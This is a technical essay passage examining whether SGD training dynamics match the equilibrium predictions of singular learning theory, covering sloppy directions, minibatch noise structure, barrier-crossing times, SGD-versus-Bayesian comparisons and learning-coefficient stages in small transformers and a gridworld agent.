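In a nonlinear network, the curvatures at the end of training may say little about what happened earlier. *Geometry of learning dynamics* (2026) contrasts the simple "lazy" regime, in which a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, with training outside it, where the path and the curvature affect each other. A network with one input and two weights is enough to show the problem. Let its output be $abx$, let the target be $sx$ with $s>0$, and let $x$ have variance 1. The excess loss is

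$$K=\tfrac12(ab-s)^2.$$

At $a = b = 0$ there is a saddle point. If both weights start equal and small, their product $p = ab$ follows

$$\frac{dp}{d\tau}=2p(s-p),$$

so learning is slow at first because $p$ is small. The curvature along the path is $-s$ at the saddle, zero when $p = s/3$, and $2s$ at the solution. The time to learn half the target is

$$\tau_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{p_0}-1\right),$$

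where $p_0$ is the initial product. It depends on the initial scale, which the final curvature $2s$ does not contain.

Suppose a network has two independent parts of this kind. The first has target strength 2 and starts at $p_0 = 10^{-6}$, and the second has strength 1 and starts at $p_0 = 0.01$. The second reaches half its target at $\tau = 2.3$, and the first does so at $\tau = 3.6$. The quadratic formula predicts the opposite order, because the first part has twice the final curvature, 4 compared with 2. If both parts started with the same product, the first would be learned first. The spectrum at the end of training is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which part was learned first.

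The delay can be small in practice. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compares how lazy networks and "rich" networks, which change their internal features during training, learn the exclusive-or task. The rich networks started learning later, as the theory of linear networks predicts, but only slightly.

The two-weight example also has an exactly flat direction at the solution, along the curve $ab = s$, which comes from a symmetry of the model. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, so the starting weights determine where on the curve it ends. A thermal sampler would again keep moving along the flat direction instead of stopping at one point.

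Steep directions can also deviate from quadratic behavior. On a fixed quadratic loss, gradient descent converges along every direction with $\eta h_i < 2$ and diverges along the others. In deep networks, the largest curvature often rises to around $2/\eta$ during training, and the weights then oscillate instead of converging or diverging. *Geometry of learning dynamics* cites this behavior, called the "edge of stability", as a case where gradient descent does not settle into the minimum. The steepest direction may then be less settled than some flatter ones.

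### When a neglected direction starts to matter

Whether a direction is sloppy depends on the data. Consider a linear model with one input that has variance $10^{-6}$ in training and variance 1 in deployment. If the corresponding weight is off by 1, the excess training loss is

$$\tfrac12\times10^{-6}\times1^2=5\times10^{-7},$$

and after deployment it is $\tfrac12\times1\times1^2 = 0.5$, a million times larger. Halving the error in the weight takes a training time of about 690,000, or 6.9 million steps at a learning rate of 0.1. A run that stops at $\tau = 10^5$ still has a deployment loss of 0.41.

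Gaussian-process regression, a more flexible model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, behaves similarly. *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors using Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that training converges quickly for patterns with large eigenvalues, which lie where data are dense. Away from the data, the patterns that converge slowly remain unlearned and the predictions return towards the prior. The paper calls this nonconvergence benign because it may add little test error where there are few data. In an example in *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025), patterns from about the tenth onward lie outside the range of the data, and the error there is large, which is harmless only while new inputs resemble the training inputs.

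In the linear example, a thermal sampler would provide some warning, because its samples have different values of the weight and would make different predictions on deployment inputs. A single stopped run has no such spread to check. Several runs would provide a warning only if their initial weights varied enough along that direction. If all of them started near zero and the correct weight is 1, they would all make nearly the same wrong predictions.

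## Does the noise in gradient descent bring a network to equilibrium?

Without noise, gradient descent ends at a point that depends on where it started, but a long enough Langevin chain samples the Bayesian posterior from any starting point. If the minibatch noise in SGD acted like Langevin noise, long training would bring a network to this posterior, which is the equilibrium that singular learning theory describes. The noise would need the right strength in every direction, and the weights would need enough time to spread out.

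### Noise that follows the curvature

Let $w$ be the distance from a minimum along a direction of curvature $h$. One step of SGD with learning rate $\eta$ changes it to

$$w' = (1-\eta h)\,w - \eta\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the gradient noise, with variance $C$. In the long run the variance $v$ of $w$ satisfies $v = (1-\eta h)^2v + \eta^2C$, which gives

$$v = \frac{\eta C}{h(2-\eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta C}{2h}$$

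when $\eta h$ is small. The average excess loss along this direction is $\tfrac12hv \approx \eta C/4$.

Langevin noise has the same $C$ in every direction, so each direction contributes the same excess loss. This is equipartition again, at inverse temperature $t = 2/(\eta C)$. Minibatch noise tends to be stronger where the loss is steeper. When the network reproduces the true distribution, the covariance of the gradients from single examples is the Fisher information matrix, which there equals the Hessian. Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples divides it by $B$. So $C = ch$ with $c = 1/B$, and

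$$v \approx \frac{\eta c}{2},\qquad \text{total excess loss} \approx \frac{\eta c}{4}\sum_i h_i.$$

The variance no longer depends on the curvature, and the excess loss is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) compares the two kinds of noise and notes that finite steps add fluctuation in the steepest directions, which is the effect of the factor $2-\eta h$.

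The table applies both formulas to the example spectrum from earlier sections, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $B = 100$. The Langevin column is for dynamics without a tether, at a temperature where the fluctuations in the steepest directions match SGD's.

| Directions | Excess loss, SGD | Excess loss, Langevin at $t = 2{,}000$ | Steps to relax, $1/(\eta h)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with $h = 1$ | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 10 |
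| 100 with $h = 10^{-3}$ | 0.000025 | 0.025 | $10^4$ |
| 1,000 with $h = 10^{-6}$ | 0.00000025 | 0.25 | $10^7$ |

Nearly all of the SGD loss comes from ten directions, while most of the Langevin loss comes from the thousand sloppiest. No single temperature describes the SGD column, because a thermal system with the same variance would need $t = 2{,}000$ in the steepest directions and $t = 2\times10^9$ in the sloppiest. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) finds a limit in which the fluctuations are equal in all directions and detailed balance holds exactly, so every movement is as common as its reverse. But equal fluctuations would be the thermal equilibrium only if the loss curved equally in every direction, which it does not.

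*Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) reviews the evidence on how closely noise is proportional to curvature in real networks. Earlier studies found a close match for a convolutional image network, a reasonably good one for a transformer, and a high cosine similarity between the noise and curvature matrices across several image models. In theory, however, even a small mismatch between predictions and labels can break the proportionality. Cosine similarity is also a weak test here because the few largest eigenvalues dominate it, so it could be high even if the noise in sloppy directions were far from proportional to $h$.

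If the noise also had a small isotropic part, so that its variance along a direction with curvature $h$ were $C = \sigma^2 + ch$, only directions with curvature below $\sigma^2/c$ would behave thermally. If a network trained with squared error fits every example exactly, there is no minibatch noise at the solution, so $c = 0$ and SGD stops there.

### Ten million steps

Along a direction of curvature $h$, the effect of the starting point decays over about $1/(\eta h)$ steps. At a learning rate of 0.1 and $h = 10^{-6}$, this is ten million steps. In the previous section's example, a run that started at distance 1 in such a direction was still 0.90 away after a million steps. The noise would eventually spread the weight by only about 0.022, and the effect of the starting point takes about 38 million steps to shrink to that size. Until then, the position along sloppy directions mostly reflects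 the initial weights, whatever shape the noise has.

The usual way of drawing minibatches weakens the noise further. Most training shuffles the data and uses every example once per epoch. If the weights are held fixed, the gradients from one epoch average to the full gradient, so the noise terms sum to zero. Later steps in an epoch therefore tend to cancel the noise from earlier ones. Steep directions relax too quickly for this to matter, but noise accumulates along a sloppy direction over many epochs, so most of it cancels.

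Kühn and Rosenow calculate the correlation exactly and find that the variance is the same in every direction with curvature above a crossover value, as before, but proportional to the curvature below it. Without momentum, their correlation formula puts the crossover at about $3/(\eta M)$, where $M$ is the number of batches per epoch. With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, the crossover is about 0.06. A direction with $h = 10^{-3}$ would then have a variance 60 times smaller than the simple formula predicts, and one with $h = 10^{-6}$ a variance 60,000 times smaller. Thermal noise, by contrast, produces the largest variance in the flattest directions.

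For the 5,000 largest curvatures of a LeNet image classifier, their formula gives loss fluctuations 62% smaller than assuming constant variance would, so the effect extends to directions that matter for the loss. Their theory still assumes a quadratic minimum, noise that doesn't depend on the weights, and an infinitely long run.

### The noise floor

According to an informal argument from December 2025, SGD's noise might let the theory apply as soon as training reaches a noise floor, without the infinite data and exact minima that the theorems require. Minibatch noise keeps the average loss above this floor, which is set by the learning rate divided by the batch size. Many combinations of weights differ in loss by less than the floor, so they are effectively equivalent for the optimiser, as if they formed a singularity. The idea is attractive because large training runs do seem to end near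 such a floor.

The worked spectrum supports the first half of the argument. With the settings above, the floor is about 0.0025. If every weight starts at distance 1 from the solution, the thousand sloppiest directions contribute a total excess loss of 0.0005, which is already below the floor. The hundred middle directions contribute 0.05 at first, and this falls to the floor after about 15,000 steps. The loss curve looks flat from then on, although the sloppiest weights have by that point moved only 0.15% of the way to the solution.

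The second half requires the weights to spread over all the combinations that look equivalent, so that regions with more volume receive more probability. SGD doesn't do this. After 15,000 steps the sloppy weights have hardly moved, and much longer training would determine them despite the noise floor, because the noise along a sloppy direction is weak too. In one step along a direction with $h = 10^{-6}$, the gradient is about a hundredth of the noise, but averaged over ten thousand steps the two are equal. After tens of millions of steps SGD has learned the direction to within 0.022, a much smaller error than the overall noise floor would suggest. Sloppy directions therefore stay hidden in this model because training is too short. A substantial isotropic component in the noise would change the final spread, but the relaxation time would still be ten million steps.

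### Where the noise pushes

Noise can also favour some solutions over others by moving the weights along a valley of equal loss. The weights fluctuate across the valley, so their average loss is slightly above the loss at the valley floor, and the difference is larger where the walls are steeper. The weights therefore drift slowly towards places where the fluctuations raise the average loss less.

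For minibatch noise with $C = ch$, the cost is $\frac{\eta c}{4}\sum_i h_i$. For Langevin noise, integrating over the directions across the valley gives an effective cost of

$$\frac{1}{2t}\sum_i\log h_i.$$

Langevin noise favors halving a curvature of $10^{-6}$ as strongly as halving a curvature of 1, whereas SGD favors the first change a million times less than the second.

The preference for flat minima therefore differs from the Bayesian preference for volume, even when both lead to solutions that people would call simple, and the two can conflict. For example, one solution might have 10 directions of curvature 1 and another 1,000 directions of curvature 0.005, with all other directions exactly flat. The traces are 10 and 5, so SGD's drift would favour the second solution if a valley connected them. At $t = 10^4$ and $\gamma = 1$, the exact complexity penalties are 46 and 1,966, so the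 posterior overwhelmingly favours the first.

In *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2026) derive the slow motion of a broad class of noisy algorithms along the zero-loss set in the limit of small learning rates. They too find that the structure of the noise changes the form of the limiting process.

Corlouer (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, watched this motion in models with one or two weights. In one of them the loss is proportional to

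$$w_1^2\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2,$$

which is zero along the whole line $w_1 = 0$. The learning coefficient is $1/2$ on most of the line and $1/3$ at the origin, so the posterior eventually concentrates at the origin. Starting from random points on the line, SGD moved in the same direction. Noise kicks $w_1$ off the line, and from there the gradient points partly towards the origin, so the path zigzags inwards. The drift slows as the walls get flatter. At Corlouer's learning rate of 0.01 and batch size of 20, the cost formula implies that moving from $w_2 = 1$ to $w_2 = 0.1$ would take millions of steps. After 5,000 steps, the runs had not reached the origin and their distribution did not match the posterior.

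When Corlouer replaced $w_1^2$ with $w_1^4$, the runs stayed where they were. For models of this type, which are linear in the input, Corlouer shows that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian near a critical point. The Hessian is now zero everywhere on the line, so the minibatch noise vanishes there and the weights stay on it. The posterior does concentrate at the origin, but only logarithmically, because the learning coefficient is $1/4$ everywhere on the line and only the multiplicity differs at the origin. With 5,000 examples, the posterior's peak would still be about 0.3 wide, so the contrast Corlouer draws between it and the stuck runs is weaker than it seems.

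The sceptical essay *My impression of singular learning theory* says there is a reason for SGD to be attracted to broad basins but not to singular points. These toy models largely support this. The drift leads to a singular point when curvature happens to be lower in that direction, and it fails to do so when the curvature is already zero.

*Stochastic Collapse* (2023) describes another mechanism, in which SGD's noise draws large networks towards simpler subnetworks with fewer independent parameters. These subnetworks form invariant sets, which SGD cannot leave once it is exactly inside one. An example with one weight shows how noise can have this effect. Suppose each step multiplies the weight by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the mean grows, but one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.9, so a typical run shrinks towards zero. This mechanism favours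 simplicity without comparing volumes, and it works only because the noise vanishes at zero. Langevin noise, which has the same strength everywhere, would push the weight away again.

### Crossing from one solution to another

If two sets of solutions have a barrier between them, reaching equilibrium also requires crossing it. For Langevin noise, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, proved how long this takes when the starting solutions are singular. Let $\Delta$ be the height of the barrier, the lowest peak loss on any path between the two sets. As $t$ grows, the mean crossing time follows

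$$\mathbb{E}[T] \sim A\,t^{\,d/2-\lambda}(\log t)^{m-1}e^{t\Delta},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights, $\lambda$ and $m$ are the learning coefficient and multiplicity of the starting set, and the constant $A$ depends on the volume near that set and on the curvatures at the saddle. Time here corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps.

The formula divides the probability mass near the starting set, which shrinks like $t^{-\lambda}(\log t)^{m-1}$, by the rate at which probability can pass through the saddle, which shrinks like $t^{-d/2}e^{-t\Delta}$. For a regular minimum $\lambda = d/2$, so the power of $t$ cancels and we recover the classical formula. When $\lambda$ is smaller, the mass shrinks more slowly, so the stay near the starting set is longer.

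With ten weights and $t = 10^4$, lowering $\lambda$ from 5 to 2 makes the stay about $10^{12}$ times as long, ignoring constants. Raising the barrier by 0.0028 would have the same effect. Even a low barrier matters at this temperature, since the stay at even a regular minimum behind a barrier of 0.01 has an exponential factor of about $10^{43}$. A training run is too short for such crossings, so its final solution may not reflect each set's equilibrium probability.

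The theorem assumes an analytic loss, weights that wrap around like angles, exactly two separate sets of optimal weights, and a single ordinary saddle between them. It gives the mean crossing time, which alone does not determine the chance of a crossing within a fixed training run. Wang and Zhu present it as a step towards predicting how long a learned behaviour survives continued training, a question they take from AI safety. They note, however, that the two sets may compute the same function. Extending the result to SGD would require handling noise that varies with the weights and showing that a continuous diffusion still approximates SGD over such long times.

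Corlouer's one-weight experiments suggest that these are serious obstacles. In the first, the loss is proportional to $(w+w_0)^2(w-w_0)^4$, with a regular minimum at $-w_0$ and a degenerate one at $w_0$. With $w_0 = 1.8$, nearly all of 10,000 runs ended up at the degenerate minimum within 500 steps, as the theory would predict for the posterior. But increasing $w_0$ made escape easier, even though it raises the barrier in proportion to $w_0^6$, which would have made thermal crossing exponentially slower.

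The step size explains the difference. The regular minimum gets sharper as $w_0$ grows, and gradient descent diverges when $\eta h$ exceeds 2. At $w_0 = 1.8$, $\eta h$ is 1.7 or 3.4, depending on which of the two normalisations in Corlouer's write-up one uses, so the runs were leaving a minimum that was too sharp, or nearly too sharp, for their step size.

In the second experiment, the minimum at $-w_0$ was also degenerate, with $\lambda = 1/4$ compared with $1/6$ at $w_0$. No run left the basin where it started, with or without momentum. More runs ended at $w_0$ only because its wider basin contained more of the starting points. The posterior, by contrast, concentrates entirely at $w_0$ as the amount of data grows.

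### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, make the most direct attempt to put SGD itself into the language of singular learning theory. They model late training as diffusion through a porous medium, like water seeping through soil. The pores are regions of low loss, and the local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how much room the pores offer. Two more exponents describe the motion:

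- The spectral dimension $d_s$ measures how fast SGD reaches new places. The volume it has visited after $s$ steps grows like $s^{d_s/2}$.
- The walk dimension $d_w$ measures how fast it gets away from where it started. Its displacement grows like $s^{1/d_w}$. Ordinary Brownian motion has $d_w = 2$, and a larger value means slower motion.

A relation from the physics of porous media, the Alexander–Orbach relation, connects the three:

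$$d_w = \frac{2\lambda}{d_s},\qquad\text{so the displacement grows like } s^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)}.$$

To get a stationary distribution, they choose a length scale $\xi$ over which to average the small-scale structure and obtain a diffusion coefficient $D_\xi = \xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s}$. Where $D_\xi$ is roughly constant, the steady state is

$$p(w)\propto e^{-\eta L(w)/D_\xi}.$$

This has the form of a posterior whose inverse temperature, $\eta/D_\xi$, depends on the region's $\lambda$. Hennick and De Baerdemacker call it a tempered posterior and interpret the tempering as accessibility, since SGD can't easily reach some regions that the posterior includes. With $\xi = 0.5$, a region with $\lambda/d_s = 1.5$ has $D_\xi = 2$ and one with $\lambda/d_s = 2$ has $D_\xi = 4$, so the temperature in the first is half that in the second.

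They measured displacement and $\lambda$ while continuing to train three small language models and fine-tuning three image classifiers:

| Network | Displacement exponent | $\lambda$ | $d_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 0.33 | 32 | 21.4 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 0.32 | 76.1 | 48.3 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.49 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| ResNet18 | 0.004 | 72.05 | 0.57 |
| ResNet34 | 0.004 | 73.5 | 0.62 |
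| VGG16 | 0.001 | 159.7 | 0.14 |

A power law fits the displacement very well, with an $r^2$ of 0.98 for the language models and about 1 for the image classifiers, but this doesn't test the relation between the exponents or show whether $\lambda$ controls the displacement. Hennick and De Baerdemacker obtain $d_s$ by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the displacement and multiplying its slope by $2\lambda$. If the estimate of $\lambda$ were twice as large, $d_s$ would double and the fit would be equally good.

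The same applies to their prediction that $d_s$ never exceeds $\lambda$. With $d_s$ defined this way, the prediction only means that the displacement exponent is at most one half. When they trained TinyStories-1M with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the exponent was 0.57 and $d_s$ exceeded $\lambda$. They state that the theory doesn't cover such optimisers, which most large networks are trained with.

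Their results for 50 networks of the same shape, trained on MNIST from different initial weights, are more revealing. The estimates of $\lambda$ all lay between 18 and 24, while $d_s$ ranged from $-0.3$ to 15.5, so most of the variation in how these networks moved is unrelated to $\lambda$. For large batches and low learning rates, they also report a strong correlation between a network's average $\lambda$ and its total displacement. This is the best independent support, because it doesn't rely on the fitted dimension.

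The runs in the table were also very short when measured by training time, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The language models took 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and the final SGD phase for the image classifiers took 2,000 steps at the same rate. In the resulting training times of 0.01 and 0.02, only directions with curvatures of around 50 to 100 or more could relax. An exponent of 0.004 means that displacement grows by about 3% between the first step and the two-thousandth. A porous medium would produce such slow movement, but so would a network that has barely begun to explore its surroundings.

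The step from diffusion to a posterior also depends on replacing the diffusion matrix with a single number. The proof assumes noise proportional to the Hessian and shows that the matrix gets arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity as the learning rate falls or the batch size grows, but only because all its entries go to zero. The ratios between the noise in different directions stay the same, and in the calculation at the start of this section, those ratios made the stationary variance equal in all directions. For a quadratic minimum with this noise, the stationary distribution is therefore not the tempered posterior at any learning rate.

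Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the stationary distribution on the moons dataset, where a classifier must separate two interlocking crescents of points. They trained 500 networks with two hidden layers of 64 units from different starting points, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared the share in each cluster with an approximate posterior from SGLD. SGD alone put a larger share in one cluster than the posterior did. After they corrected for the tempering, the two distributions nearly matched (Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009).

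This agreement is not fully independent of the SGD results, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose $\xi = 0.5$ after examining how well different values fitted the observed SGD distribution. The choice affects both the size of the correction and where diffusion is faster. They describe diffusion as faster where $\lambda$ is small, which follows from their formula when $\xi$ is above 1, but for $\xi = 0.5$ the formula gives the reverse. The SGLD chains also started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest $\lambda$, so the shape of the reference distribution depends partly on SGD. Hitchcock and Hoogland stress that such samplers are not guaranteed to explore a posterior globally, although they do recover useful local information.

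The theory also assumes that a steady state exists. The conference abstract limits the claim to plain SGD and qualifies the steady state with "if it exists". Each moons network trained for 800 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, which is a training time of 8 (steps times learning rate), so directions with curvature much below 0.1 did not have time to reach a steady state.

### Do trained networks resemble Bayesian ones anyway?

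SGD might still find the same functions as Bayesian inference without reaching equilibrium. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained $10^4$ to $10^6$ copies of a network for each experiment, each from new random weights, and counted how often each function appeared. They defined a function by its labels on a test set, and considered only functions that classify every training example correctly. To get the Bayesian probabilities, they estimated how often random weights would produce each function, using a Gaussian-process approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

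The two probabilities agreed closely across several architectures, datasets and optimisers. The Bayesian probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probability. These functions were simple and had low test error. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise mainly because of the mapping from weights to functions, and that the optimiser has a smaller effect. Changing the batch size or the optimiser measurably shifted the probabilities.

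The experiments don't show that SGD equilibrates. In most of them, training stopped at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy. The agreement between SGD and the Bayesian posterior must come from random initialization, which already makes simple functions much more likely, and from training that largely preserves this bias. The tasks had only two classes, and the Bayesian values were approximate. The agreement is also between functions, so it doesn't support the idea that individual weights follow the posterior.

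*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It uses the term "strong volume hypothesis" for the claim that training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior. It considers this likely false for real networks, because SGD takes too long to mix and its distribution is not Bayesian at small scales. It considers a weaker version more plausible, in which the optimiser only has to pick low-loss weights in a way that is reasonably fair relative to the prior.

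Later tests of the weaker idea gave conflicting results. In 2024, Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network correctly classified a training set of up to 32 examples. These networks generalised worse than ones trained with SGD. In 2026, Yang and others used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate the volume of solutions on larger datasets. In many of their models, most of the low-loss volume consisted of solutions that generalised at least as well as those SGD found. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) set out to reconcile these results in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*.

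Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between, with networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights that could each be only $+1$ or $-1$. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. They calculated how many networks have each combination from the corrections needed to make the walk visit all combinations equally. Among networks with perfect training accuracy, the count peaked so sharply at one test accuracy that a randomly sampled network would almost certainly have it. The advantage of gradient training over this test accuracy generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

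This makes the earlier results compatible, though binary networks trained on a few hundred images are far from current practice. Equal test accuracy is also a weak form of agreement, because two methods can be equally accurate on average while reaching different solutions, and that difference matters for arguments about which solution training selects.

Comparing SGD with the Bayesian posterior at realistic scale requires sampling the posterior of a large network. In experiments with a ResNet-20 on images and a recurrent network on film reviews, Bayesian predictions were clearly worse than those of SGD. "Cold" posteriors, which penalise loss more heavily than Bayes' rule does, predicted better than the Bayesian posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) then used a more accurate sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows long trajectories using gradients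 over the full dataset and is guaranteed to sample the true posterior given unlimited time.

One critic reads this study as finding that the sampled ensembles generalise worse than SGD, and argues that the chains never covered the posterior properly. The standard check compares the variation between chains with the variation within each. By this check, about 91% of predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews had mixed well, but some of the weights had mixed very badly. The critic argues that the chains jumped between basins without spending more time in the larger ones, and so gave too much weight to small basins that generalise poorly.

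Poor mixing more naturally suggests chains that stay in separate regions, but these would also fail to represent the regions' relative volumes. Some poor mixing in weight space is harmless, however. Reordering a network's hidden units gives an equally large region with identical predictions, so a chain can skip that region without affecting the predictions. The check can't distinguish this case from the harmful one. The critic also assumes that exact Bayesian inference can't generalise worse than SGD, which is true on average only if the prior and likelihood match the problems at hand. A Gaussian prior over weights isn't guaranteed to match them, so a Bayesian ensemble that did worse than SGD would not by itself show that the sampler had failed.

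## Do learning coefficients measured during training behave as the equilibrium theory predicts?

The free energy formula predicts the order in which a Bayesian learner finds solutions. With little data, the posterior concentrates on simple solutions with high loss, and as $n$ grows it moves to complex solutions with low loss. If training finds solutions in the same order, the loss should fall in steps while the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) rises in steps, a pattern known as "opposing staircases".

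Suppose solution 2 has a lower loss than solution 1 but a higher coefficient. Their free energies are equal when $nL_1+\lambda_1\log n = nL_2+\lambda_2\log n$, so the posterior switches at the sample size $n^*$ where

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{L_1-L_2}.$$

A solution with both a lower loss and a lower coefficient is preferred at every $n$, so only the constant terms that this formula omits can cause a switch to it. Since later switches happen at larger $n^*$, each one must reduce the loss by less per unit increase in $\lambda$ than the one before.

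### Training steps as sample size

Applying the theory to training requires a quantity to use as $n$. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* proposes the number of examples seen so far, which is $BS$ after $S$ steps with batches of size $B$. For the theory to apply with this choice, the weights at step $S$ must resemble a draw from the posterior for $BS$ examples, and training must move between solutions fast enough to keep up as $n$ grows. The escape times in the previous section make the second condition doubtful wherever a barrier separates the solutions.

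The proposal also leaves out the learning rate. Halving it halves how far each step moves the weights but doesn't change $BS$. And when training repeats a fixed data set, later epochs add no new examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* explicitly does not equate sample size with training time, and it treats which solution is chosen and when the move happens as separate questions.

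### Polygons in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* was the first paper to compare the two kinds of transition directly. Its 18-parameter network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in the known solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A 6-gon represents all six inputs, while a 5-gon ignores one.

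The exact coefficients are 7 for the 5-gon and 8.5 for the 6-gon, which is higher because representing the sixth input fixes three more parameters. Their losses are 0.06874 and 0.04819, respectively, so the crossover formula gives $n^*\approx445$. The researchers also included the difference in prior density between the two solutions, a constant term that adds 2.75 to the free energy of the 6-gon and raises the crossover by about a third, to 601.

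They then sampled the posterior with a Markov chain method, using ten data sets at each sample size, and saw the 6-gon overtake the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples. This is good evidence that the free energy formula can work at modest $n$, but the agreement depends on which normalisation the sampler used. The paper writes the likelihood as proportional to $e^{-\|x-f\|^2/2}$, where $x$ is the input and $f$ its reconstruction. If the sampler used this form, the loss per example would be half the squared error used above, and the same calculation would put the switch near 1,300. This is also an easy case for the formula, because near both polygons the loss is quadratic apart from exactly flat directions.

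The SGD comparison used 1,000 examples and 4,500 epochs, with runs starting near a 4-gon so that they would pass through high-loss solutions. About a quarter of 30 random seeds produced a transition. In another experiment, 400 runs started from posterior samples at $n=100$. The runs plateaued at losses that match the known polygons, and the estimated coefficient rose whenever the loss dropped.

But the switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which the posterior clearly makes, never appeared in SGD. Some runs went instead from the 5-gon to a variant that has a better bias for the ignored input, a learning coefficient of 8.5 and a loss of 0.0618. SGD made this move with 1,000 examples, but by the free energy formula with the prior terms, the variant has more posterior mass than the plain 5-gon only above about 1,600. At that point the 6-gon's free energy is 19 lower than either's, so the two solutions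 together hold about a hundred-millionth of the posterior.

Under the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior ranking of the two also switches at some $n$. This requirement is weak because, if we ignore the constants, the crossover equation has a solution whenever the loss falls and the coefficient rises. Any learning process that reduces loss by adding complexity therefore satisfies the hypothesis, even if it has nothing to do with a posterior.

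### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues followed two transformers through training. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 and learned linear regression from examples in its input. They smoothed each LLC curve and divided training into stages at the points where the curve was level. Then they looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

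In the language model, the stages line up well with recognisable skills:

- Up to step 900, the model learns which token tends to follow which.
- By step 6,500, it has learned common longer phrases and uses the position of each token.
- Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, attention heads form that look at the previous token.
- By step 17,000, further heads use these to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. The two kinds of head together make up an "induction circuit".

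Neither model showed a notable change in its last stage. The match between changes in the LLC curve and the appearance of skills is informative because the curve contains no information about bigrams or attention heads, and other random seeds gave similar stages. Hessian statistics did not show clear stage boundaries in the regression model. However, the comparison shows only that the loss landscape changes when a skill appears, as we would expect under both a Bayesian and a purely dynamical account.

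The estimate falls in the language model while the previous-token heads form, and in the regression model from step 40,000 to step 320,000. During the regression model's fall, many weights in its final normalisation layer shrink to zero, which leaves other weights with no effect on the output. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the fall. They say that no current theory of neural network development accounts for these stages.

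In the equilibrium theory, loss and $\lambda can both fall in a transition only if the constants favour the solution that the posterior leaves, as noted above. This happens with the earlier solutions $A$ and $B$, where the posterior moves from $B$, with a coefficient of 505, to $A$, with 100, at about 24 million examples. With $\gamma=1$, the finite-scale coefficient would fall from 485 to 100 in this transition if measured at $t = 24$ million, but rise from 10 to 100 if measured at $t=10{,}000$. A curve at one temperature therefore cannot establish even whether the limiting coefficient went up or down.

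The falls in the estimated learning coefficient are hard to attribute to the slope of the loss. A slope lowers the usual estimate, so the estimate should rise as the loss levels off, as it did in Cai's MNIST runs. This effect could explain some of the rises early in training.

Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied a case where one solution replaces another. They also trained transformers on linear regression, but drew the problems from a fixed set of tasks. With an intermediate number of tasks, the transformers first approximated ridge regression, which works on unseen tasks, and later specialised in the training tasks. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing tradeoff during training between the general solution, which is simpler, and the specialised one, which has lower loss on the training distribution. They support this explanation with LLC estimates. This is a more demanding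 case than the gradual addition of skills, because the network loses an ability. But the final change still lowers the training loss, so gradient descent would also tend to produce it.

### An agent in a gridworld

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* tests the prediction on an agent that has to reach a piece of cheese in an 11 by 11 grid. The cheese is in the top-left corner in some levels and at a random location in the rest. The agent typically goes through three phases during training. At first it moves up or left at random. Later it heads for the corner, passing through the cheese only if the cheese is on the way. Finally, it learns to go straight to the cheese.

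Regret, which replaces the loss here, fell sharply at each transition, and the LLC estimate rose. Over 25 runs, the mean estimates in the three phases were 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. The differences between phases are much larger than the spread within them, so the rise does not depend on selecting favourable runs. In every run, the estimate declined gradually during the last phase, while the policy hardly changed.

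The timing of the first switch provides a further test. The researchers fitted the number of gradient steps it takes with the formula

$$-180+688\,\alpha+15.1\,h,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of levels with randomly placed cheese and $h$ is the agent's planning horizon, the inverse of one minus the discount factor. The fit explains 99% of the variance. A longer horizon makes a detour less costly, so the difference in regret shrinks and the crossover formula predicts a later switch, as observed. But the gradient shrinks too, so ordinary gradient descent would also take longer.

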